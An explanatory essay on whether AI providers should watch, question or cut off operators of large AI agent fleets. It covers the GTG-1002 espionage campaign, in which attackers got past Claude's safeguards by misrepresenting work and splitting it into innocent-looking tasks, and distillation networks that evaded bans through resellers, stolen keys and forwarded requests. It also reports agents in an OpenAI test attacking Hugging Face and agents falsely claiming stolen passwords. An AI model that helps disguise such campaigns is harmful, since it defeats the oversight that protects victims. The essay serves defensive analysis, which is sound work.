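# Should AI companies monitor, question or cut off operators who run large fleets of AI agents?

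## Agent fleets and the companies that supply them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. It tries something, reads the result and tries again until it finishes or gets stuck. One person or firm can now run hundreds or thousands of agents at once, usually by renting a model from a provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs the model and sells access to it. Every step of a rented agent passes through the provider's computers, so the provider could watch the work, ask what it is for, or stop it. People disagree about how much of that it should do.

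Researchers have never agreed on what separates an agent from a chatbot. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University, describes four properties that come in degrees instead of drawing a line: how complex the system's goal is, how complex its surroundings are, how far it makes and revises its own plan, and whether it acts directly or only advises a person. By that measure, a program that breaks into a network alone is more of an agent than a chatbot that coaches a human hacker. The report's account of what agents can do is now out of date. Participants asked one agent to reserve a library book, and it reserved the wrong one at the wrong branch. Two years later METR, an organisation that measures AI systems on long tasks, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do "at least" 16 hours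 of work, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

The operator is the person or organisation that launches agents and sets their task. A fleet is many agents working for one operator, whether or not they communicate with each other. A swarm is a fleet whose agents communicate and divide the work among themselves. The word "swarm" marks a real difference, though some people dislike it because it sounds sinister. In other fleets, the operator's software hands out the jobs, so the plan is written down somewhere, whereas much of a swarm's plan exists only in the agents' messages to each other.

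### Three fleets with ordinary purposes

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, moved all 535,496 lines of its code from one programming language (Zig) to another (Rust) in 11 days. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he ran about 50 workflows. Each was a loop in which one agent wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another round of work applied the fixes. The reviewing agents received only the change and none of the author's reasoning. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, or about 64 agents in total. Within two minutes of the first full run, the agents were wiping out each other's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible.

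The port cost around $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model before its release, so his comparison is a guess from an interested party. The quality of the new code is easier to check. It passed Bun's full test suite before he merged it, and the 19 faults that users and developers later traced to the port now have fixes.

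OpenAI's example is a far larger swarm. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's agents settled a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It succeeded 88 hours after the first agents started, by which time its agents had sent each other 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Staff steered the work throughout, pulling agents off other problems once this one looked promising and passing the best ideas from group to group. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost at "millions of dollars".

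The largest of the three fleets was Anthropic's, which had no single task. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, The Business Times reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Operators run large fleets mostly to save time. In tests that Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 5.5 model, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, the biggest gain came from going from one agent to 10. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes how much extra agents help using a parameter from economics, λ, which is 1 when a task splits perfectly and lower when the agents get in each other's way. In the usual form of the economic model, N agents finish N^λ times as fast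 as one agent and use N^(1−λ) times as many agent-hours. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of one recent OpenAI model. At those values, 100 agents finish 10 to 25 times as fast as one, and the operator pays for four to ten times as many agent-hours.

Fleets may do more than speed up work. Researchers from Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams of agents beat single agents on certain tests even when the single agent had plenty of time, and that the single agent couldn't do one task at all. Nobody knows yet how far that generalises. But Noam Brown, who speaks for OpenAI's work in this area, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well on the fluid problem, and that he would give the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit and the model the rest. If he is right, the number of agents is a poor measure of how much an operator can do, and any rule that starts at, say, 1,000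 agents would miss a smaller fleet running a better model.

### The path of one request

Take a small retailer that wants to compare its suppliers' prices, and launches 200 agents to read their websites.

1. The retailer writes the task. At this point nobody else knows what it is for.
2. The retailer's software splits the job into 200 parts. For each agent it composes a request that holds the instructions, the list of tools and the record of what the agent has done so far. It sends the request through the provider's API, the interface through which an operator's own software reaches the model, together with a key that belongs to the retailer's account.
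3. The provider's servers check the key and count the tokens for the bill. They may also run a classifier, an automated system that labels requests or accounts as acceptable or suspect. The provider can see the account, the time, the internet address and the full text.
4. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a line of text that names an action, such as opening a certain page. The provider can see this as well.
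5. The retailer's software carries out the action. The supplier's website receives a visit from the retailer's address, or from a server that the retailer rents. The website's owner can see the address, the timing, the pages and whatever the agent types into them. The owner cannot see the instructions, and has no sure way to tell which provider's model is behind the visit, unless the agent carries some identifier.
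6. The software pastes the contents of the page into the next request, and the loop begins again.

Toner and colleagues call the software in the middle "scaffolding". The provider sees the action that the model proposes and then the result that the operator's scaffolding sends back, but it doesn't see the action being carried out. An operator can tell the model that a real network is a practice one, and the text that reaches the provider will look the same either way.

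Operators vary in how much of the scaffolding they build themselves. In a customer survey for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 20% of organisations built their agents themselves and 47% mixed bought and home-made parts. If the provider also supplies the browser and runs it on its own machines, it can watch the visit directly. The provider can see less when another company sits between it and the operator. If the retailer rents its agents from a software firm that rents the model, the provider's records may show only the software firm, with the retailer's 200 agents mixed in with those of the firm's other customers.

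### What a provider can know

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) observed that only AI providers can directly see what people do with their tools. This is correct but incomplete, because providers see three quite different kinds of information.

Account data consists of a name, an email address and a means of payment. It identifies who pays, or claims to, but is weak evidence of what the account is used for. A university's account can serve a chemistry course or a student's attempt to break into the exam system, and a company that exists only on paper can have a valid credit card.

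Traffic data shows how many requests were sent, when, and from which addresses. It is good for identifying accounts that belong together. If 500 accounts start and stop in the same minute every day, they probably have one operator. In the Bun port, 64 agents ran day and night for 11 days and wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute at the peak. Someone who had only the traffic could tell that this was a fleet, because no human works like that, but not what it was doing. A fleet searching stolen code for weaknesses might produce much the same pattern.

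A provider can learn a good deal from content, meaning the instructions, outputs and tool calls. Anthropic has sorted sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, into nine kinds of work, including building something new, fixing something broken, and orchestrating other agents. But knowing the kind of work is not enough to establish its purpose. Fixing a broken program is the same activity whether the program schedules hospital beds or sends out fraudulent invoices. An operator can also lie in the instructions. A fleet makes concealment easier than a single agent does, because the software can split a task into pieces so small that each looks innocent, and only someone who reassembles them will see what the whole task is.

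Content is also what operators most want to keep private. The fluid-motion proof set off a dispute about this. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on a closely related problem, and OpenAI began its own effort after hearing a rumour that it later traced to them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products helped improve ...". Axios took the dispute to be about whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work. Some customers address this with contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their requests and outputs after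 answering them. This protects the customers' secrets, but it also means the provider has no stored records to check if it later becomes suspicious.

### Monitoring, questioning and cutting off

Monitoring means collecting and analyzing any of this information, whether by classifiers or by people. It covers all operators, including those who have done nothing wrong, but it does not interrupt their work, and most will never notice it. A provider can stop monitoring at any time and delete its copies, but it cannot make employees forget the unpublished customer work they have read.

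Anthropic's internal platform shows what thorough monitoring involves. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated system checks every action by the platform's 30,000 agents before it happens. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic is both provider and operator here, so no customer's privacy is at stake. A provider that monitored its customers' fleets this way would have to read everything they do.

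Questioning means asking operators who they are or what their fleet is for, either before giving them access or when something looks odd. It is more open than monitoring because operators know it is happening and can refuse. Answering takes time and may force them to describe a business plan or research idea they would rather keep private. They can easily correct a wrong impression with a second answer. But a dishonest operator will have an answer ready, and the provider cannot check it without some monitoring.

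A cut-off suspends or ends an operator's access. A provider can do this without reading any content, so in one sense it intrudes less than monitoring does, but its effects are the most severe. All the agents stop, possibly halfway through moving a company's records from one system to another. The provider can restore access in a minute, but by then the operator may have lost a week or missed a deadline. Milder versions include slowing an account down or blocking a single action, as Anthropic's internal check does.

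Toner and colleagues warned in 2024 that many of the mechanisms for observing and controlling agents may conflict with privacy and security. But a provider that gives up monitoring to protect privacy will have less information when it questions operators and will make more mistakes when it cuts them off.

### The work of an organisation

The main reason for oversight is that one operator can now do what used to need an organisation. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, and the same gains make authoritarian surveillance and tailored manipulation campaigns easier. Large frauds and spying operations used to require staff, who provided some safeguard because they could refuse, resign or talk to journalists. An operator with a fleet of agents doesn't need those people.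 The model may refuse a plainly criminal request, but an operator can get around that by hiding the purpose or splitting up the task, and then the provider may be the only outside party able to notice. Operators can also cause harm without malice, as happened in July 2026 when agents in one of OpenAI's own tests attacked the company Hugging Face.

The main argument against such measures is that most fleets do ordinary work, and large, fast, automated use is normal for customers. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that 77% of business use through its API was automation, in which customers hand over whole tasks. Coding and office work were especially prominent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code alone makes 2.6 million public contributions a week to GitHub, where programmers share code.

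If malicious fleets are rare, even a very good classifier can flag many more legitimate operators than malicious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fleet in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. Out of a million fleets, it will flag 99 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about a hundred legitimate fleets for every malicious one. Defenders of oversight can reply that a flag need not lead to a cut-off and could instead prompt a closer look or a polite email. Legitimate operators can still object that a closer look means the company examining their unpublished work, and that it may suspend their accounts before emailing them.

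## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and traced it to a group using the tool to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors it.

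The operators had built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to Claude agents. A person entered a target, and the agents mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and reported what they found. A person then read the report and approved the break-in. Once inside, the agents collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened, and sorted the data they reached by its intelligence value so that a person could decide what to take. They also kept notes, which let work resume days later without a new explanation.

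Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one database theft, they worked for two to six hours, and a human spent 5 to 20 minutes on review and approval. Anthropic's shorter post under the same title puts the human contribution at perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said the same work would otherwise have taken about 10 people, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. But he also said that humans built the scaffolding, which was the hardest part. The agents sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so somebody had to check their results.

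Anthropic investigated for ten days, during which it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. How long the group had been active before that is less clear. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified about the case in December 2025, but the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) garbles his sentence about timing. The security researcher Rob T. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, took him to mean that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. If so, the group could have used some accounts to attack people for more than three weeks before losing access.

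### Ordinary steps in an unusual order

The group relied mostly on free, standard tools that penetration testers use when organisations pay them to break into their systems and report weaknesses. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the work, but dividing it into separate jobs would have made its purpose hard to see anyway. Each job, in Anthropic's words, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Thousands of people scan a server or check whether a password works every day, and most of them are responsible for the server.

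The order of the steps is more informative. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by a director at the security vendor Cribl, gives the example of someone who lists the accounts on a network, obtains credentials, moves to a second system and then gathers data in one place. An administrator might do all four over several days of routine work, but they look like theft if they happen in quick succession across systems that one person would rarely use together.

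Suppose that one fleet in 10,000 is malicious, the invented rate used earlier, and that each suspicious step is three times as common among malicious fleets as among legitimate ones. If the steps are independent, each one in a sequence triples the odds that the fleet is malicious.

- After one step, the odds that the fleet is malicious are about 3 to 10,000.
- After five steps, they are about 243 to 10,000, so there are still 41 legitimate fleets for every malicious one.
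- After nine steps, they are about 19,683 to 10,000, or two to one that the fleet is malicious.

Real steps are not independent, which makes the provider's job harder than this. A paid penetration tester who has done the first four steps will usually go on to the fifth, because the test is meant to find out how far an intruder could get. So the provider can use the sequence to tell an attacker from an administrator, but it is much less useful for telling an attacker from a tester. The tester differs from the attacker in having permission, which is in a contract the provider has never seen.

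The choice of targets can help a provider distinguish an attack from legitimate security testing. A testing firm is unlikely to have technology companies, chemical manufacturers and the government agencies of several countries as clients in the same few weeks. Only the provider is in a position to notice this pattern, because none of the 30 targets could see what was happening to the other 29. Lee goes further, arguing that the opening stages of the attack took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the victims' security teams could not see them. This is overstated, since scanning a server usually leaves traces on it.

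There were also signs in the traffic. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second. They took in much more data than they put out as text, which Anthropic took as confirmation that they were reading stolen material and not explaining things to a person. But speed shows only that a fleet is running, and a law firm that uses one to summarise its archive will also get back far less text than it puts in. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but doesn't say which signals its systems picked up.

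All of this requires records. The campaign used many sessions and several accounts, and the agents' work on a single target could last days. Under zero data retention, a provider can still block an obviously criminal request, but it will struggle to connect a scan with a theft that happens days later.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic later looked for patterns across 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, its employees Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared each account's actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and counted 13,873 actions that used 482 different techniques.

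Using a wide range of techniques no longer seems to be a reliable sign of a skilled and dangerous opponent, though security teams have traditionally treated it as one. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version of the study, reports that the least skilled people in the dataset used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Because the model can supply the expertise, a beginner's list of techniques now looks much like an expert's.

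The study also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the person's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. The correlation between this score and the number of techniques was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in risk. GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to the scaffolding, which let the agents move from one stage of an attack to the next and decide for themselves what to try.

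The strongest single marker of a high-risk account in the study was lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But the gap was only about ten points on a scale of 100, so a provider that watched for lateral movement alone would miss many dangerous accounts. Most of the others were at an earlier stage, with 560 accounts using Claude to write malware.

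The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. There is some circularity here too, because Claude graded the attackers' technical skill and Anthropic's own classifiers supplied part of the score. (The researchers did check what happened if they left skill out, and the ranking hardly changed.)

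The bigger problem is that we can't learn anything from banned accounts about the ones Anthropic missed. From the accounts banned for this sort of activity, the researchers chose the 832 with enough detail to analyse, which probably favours noisy attackers over careful ones. The data would not include a group that spread its work so thinly that nothing looked odd, or the parts of an attack run on another company's model. The study would look the same whether Anthropic was catching nearly every malicious fleet on its platform or one in twenty.

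It also has no comparison group of legitimate users. An honest penetration testing firm might use 16 techniques in a normal week. Without data on such users, nobody can use these figures to estimate how many innocent operators a detection system would flag, and the base-rate objection to monitoring depends on that number.

### What three groups took before the bans

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they are not a guide to typical misuse. For the cyberattacks, the report details the losses but does not give the dates of the bans. Readers can still tell what each group had done by the time it was stopped.

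The first case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a company that provides software to other businesses and, through it, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which gave access to the systems of over 40 companies. Agents did nearly all of this. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from another victim, a technology provider. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to them, but only after the data had been stolen.

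They had also stolen an API key from a legitimate Anthropic customer and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, Anthropic's records attributed the activity to the customer, who was also billed for it. Knowing who the customer was would not have helped, because someone else was using the key. Cutting off access would have stopped the attackers, but also any honest work that depended on the same key.

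In the second case, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist managed a set of agents that scouted targets and reviewed code, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' owners. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a campaign platform containing people's political opinions, as well as lists of party donors and applications from students, some of whom were minors. The hacktivist then combined this data with older leaks and set up a dark-web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Banning the account afterwards does not help the people in that database.

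The third group, GTG-10007, targeted roughly fifty organisations around the world. Its members were Chinese speakers, and two of them were undergraduates. They routinely ran swarms in which a lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. Before the ban, they had taken students' personal data from an education company, entered a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. One of their automated workflows also found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in network equipment in a single month. Even without Claude, the group can still use whatever it learned about those flaws.

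More autonomous agents do not always do more damage. Anthropic says that several of the most serious break-ins in the report came from operations in which a human directed every step. A provider that monitored only large, autonomous fleets would have missed them.

### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the 2025 report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained on LinkedIn that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as an attacker's internet addresses) that let other organisations check for the same intruder. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and existing tools could detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

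Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That reasonably answers the complaint that defenders got nothing, at least for those with an agreement, but it does not let outsiders check the company's account. Anthropic published indicators for several groups in its September 2026 report, so it seems to have changed its practice.

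Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often the humans had to step in, and where the model had failed. Guru and colleagues later answered part of this. They describe how the agents got from a public web server into one victim's internal systems, and say a human directed the final download. They do not say how many attempts it took or how many of the agents' claims were false.

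Anthropic's own estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work should also be treated with caution. It is based on the tempo and volume of requests, and it depends on what counts as work. If building the scaffolding counts, the humans did a good deal more than 10 to 20%. Anthropic also made an embarrassing mistake about speed when its post first claimed thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Lee was still using the old figure after the December hearing.

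The attackers' identity is also disputed. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was strange for Chinese state hackers to use a closely watched American model when they had their own private ones, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Klein's evidence for a Chinese link included overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier state-sponsored groups, a list of targets that would interest Chinese intelligence, and working hours of about nine to six with weekends off. He said he had more evidence that he could not disclose. Anthropic has since reported that a suspected Russian espionage group used Claude while going to great lengths to hide its malware. This makes Saade's theory look weaker, though the evidence again comes from Anthropic.

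In deciding whether providers should monitor fleets, the timing matters much more than which government paid for this one, but it is also one of the hardest things for an outsider to verify. Graham's account of the detection deserves some weight because he gave it under oath, but he was describing his own company's investigation. Anthropic's incentives are also mixed. Admitting that spies used its product is bad publicity, but the company recommends AI for defence, so a story about agents that can do the work of ten hackers is partly an advertisement.

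### Detection after the start

Taken at face value, the GTG-1002 case shows that monitoring can work. The operators lied about the campaign's purpose and split it into tasks that looked innocent, but Anthropic detected it by watching their activity over time. It could then remove their accounts and warn organisations that might not have known about the intrusion. The warnings may have been more useful than the bans, because Anthropic saw signs that the group had already handed its access to other teams, who could stay inside a victim's network without using Claude.

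But all this happened after the attacks had begun, and agents can work quickly. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Lee says the consensus answer at the December hearing was to share information about threats. He objects that this depends on people coordinating with each other, while the attacks no longer run at human speed. He exaggerates when he describes an AI system with continuous access making thousands of requests a second, since the group kept office hours and its agents had to wait for human approval. Even with the correct numbers, the attacks are still much faster than detection.

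Late detection matters less when the harm takes time to develop. The September 2026 report also describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic removed the account before the sites had built a real audience, so most of those articles had very little effect. Data theft, by contrast, does its damage as soon as someone copies the data.

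Anthropic has tried to close the gap by acting sooner. According to Guru and colleagues, its most capable models now have safeguards that immediately block some kinds of request, such as those for developing ransomware or extracting data in bulk. Security work that could be either attack or defence goes through a verification programme, so that defenders can carry on with it. Blocking works well when a single request reveals the purpose, but GTG-1002 had arranged its work so that single requests rarely would. A system that infers purpose from a sequence of requests has to let some of them through first. In the invented example above, a provider that stepped in after five steps would interrupt 41 legitimate fleets for every malicious one. If it waited for nine, it would usually be right, but the agents might already have the data.

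## The network of 24,000 accounts used to copy Claude

The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used several Claude accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply). They allegedly did this to train their own models on the answers. Many of these exchanges would have looked normal coming from an ordinary customer, so Anthropic had to work out that thousands of apparently separate customers were really a few large ones.

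### Training one model on another's answers

Distillation means using a stronger model's outputs to improve a weaker one. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. With today's language models, a developer usually sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce similar answers. The developer can also have the teacher write practice tasks for the student or grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria.

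Distillation is normal in the industry. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Anthropic distils its own models too. Toner adds that academics often distil commercial models. Most people in the field accept this as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor.

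In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. It never receives the teacher's parameters, the numbers that training produces, so nobody can copy a whole model this way. Toner says distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by supplying data that would otherwise be slow and expensive to produce.

Anthropic's complaint is that the three companies used Claude without permission. They were building competing models, which its terms of service forbid, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Because of the sales restriction, a programmer in Shanghai who only wants help with a website also has to disguise their location. A false identity therefore shows that an account is breaking Anthropic's rules, but it is weak evidence that the owner is training a model.

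### Sixteen million exchanges

The three campaigns were very different in size.

- **MiniMax** had over 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding and the use of tools by agents. Anthropic noticed while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic brought out a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
- **Moonshot** had over 3.4 million, spread over hundreds of accounts of different types. It was interested in reasoning, coding, data analysis and agents that operate a computer.
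- **DeepSeek** had over 150,000. It used Claude to mark answers, and to write inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

DeepSeek was the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged only about 690 exchanges each, which a programmer with a coding agent could easily use in a few days.

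### Accounts that move together

Anthropic published a prompt, similar to the ones it saw, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data and complete reasoning. Any consultancy might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all asking Claude to use the same narrow ability.

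Repeated instructions alone are weak evidence of copying. An insurer that uses Claude to read 50,000 claims will send almost the same instructions 50,000 times, though probably from one account, since it has no reason to pose as hundreds of customers. Identical instructions from many accounts are more suspicious, but they can also be innocent. If buyers of a popular accounting program each connect it to their own Claude account, the program's built-in instructions will arrive from all of those accounts. However, these buyers pay with their own cards and work at their own hours. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times, which suggested that software was spreading one workload across them.

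To identify who ran each group of linked accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses, metadata (the technical details attached to requests) and the servers involved. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also checked the timing of the traffic against the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions.

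Most large AI developers are working on coding agents, so a match with MiniMax's product plans would be weak evidence on its own. A request containing a named employee's details is much stronger, but Anthropic doesn't say which details matched or how many requests contained them.

Resellers make attribution harder still. These businesses, which Anthropic calls proxy services, open large numbers of accounts under false identities and sell access to people who cannot buy it directly. One of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, some of the accounts carrying traffic for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, also carried requests from DeepSeek and from the phone maker Xiaomi. Because several operators can share an account in such a network, the provider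 has to attribute individual requests rather than whole accounts. The totals it publishes for each company depend on how accurately it does this.

### What happened after the bans

Bans alone did little to stop these networks, because resellers replaced each account Anthropic banned with another. The resellers also spread their traffic between Anthropic's own API and the cloud companies that offer Claude, so if they lost access through one, they could continue through another.

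Alibaba is the clearest example. On June 10, 2026, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes the letter. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million. If both counts are right, at least 122 million of those exchanges came after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers.

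Either the campaign more than tripled its pace after Anthropic had found it, or Anthropic's first count missed most of the traffic. Neither possibility is strong evidence that bans work. According to the September report, when Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

The same report accuses seven Chinese developers in all and gives figures for five of them. The averages in the last column are the number of exchanges divided by the number of accounts and the number of days, as if every account had done an equal share.

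| Developer | Exchanges counted (2026) | Accounts described | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | More than 3,500, sending nearly 3 million a day at the peak | About 850 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380, in a case of almost 300,000 requests over ten days | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Not given | Unknown |
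| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 273, in a case of 770,609 exchanges over ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | About 13 |

A daily limit of 500 requests per account would have slowed Alibaba at its peak, along with any honest programmer whose agent made more requests than that in a day. It would not have slowed Moonshot or Xiaomi, and a legal threshold set per account would have the same gap.

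Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing much the same. The forwarding also made Moonshot's traffic hard to recognise. In February, Anthropic had listed highly repetitive prompts as a hallmark of distillation, but forwarded requests don't have that pattern because real people wrote them for their own purposes.

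Some developers needed few, if any, accounts to collect answers. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, obtained transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from apps and routing services that recorded their users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect the exchanges. Banning users whose conversations were recorded would punish people who probably didn't know about the recording, and the buyers would still have the transcripts.

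Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation and then act against all of them together. It may demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale, and it summarises Claude's reasoning to make the answers less useful for training. In one case, the model's own safeguards may have worked better than bans. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, which has stricter limits on such work, and eventually gave up. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

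### The customers behind the customer

The forwarded requests also raise a privacy problem. Anthropic's report describes a user, probably connected to the Chinese military, who thought they were using Kimi and asked it to analyse camera footage of one person's movements, and an IT worker whose requests to DeepSeek exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. The traffic from Xiaomi included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. These users had not chosen to deal with Anthropic and did not know that it could see their work.

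Anthropic's Jacob Klein blames the companies that forwarded the data. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* quotes him as saying that the same conduct by an American developer would be "a large privacy scandal". He is right about who exposed the data, but a provider that examines an operator's requests will always see what the operator's customers typed. Every honest company that builds a service on Claude passes on its users' messages, so those users have to trust two companies with them. A provider would expose fewer users if it checked payment methods and timing first, and read content only when those looked wrong.

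### Sharing signals between providers

In February, Anthropic said that no company could solve the problem alone. It called for a coordinated response from other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and was already sending them technical indicators. The June letter asked Congress to make it easier for American developers to share information about threats, to close loopholes that give Chinese developers access to advanced chips, and to penalise those responsible for distillation.

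Providers have a good practical reason to share information about suspicious accounts. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* covers a warning from three US government agencies that the companies route their requests across different accounts and platforms. Each provider then sees only a fraction of the campaign. For example, when Zhipu tried to acquire hacking skills, it used another company's model to solve the exercises and Claude mainly to mark the solutions, so neither provider's records would have contained the whole project. If one provider finds a payment card behind 300 false accounts, the others can look for the same card without any of them sharing customers' prompts.

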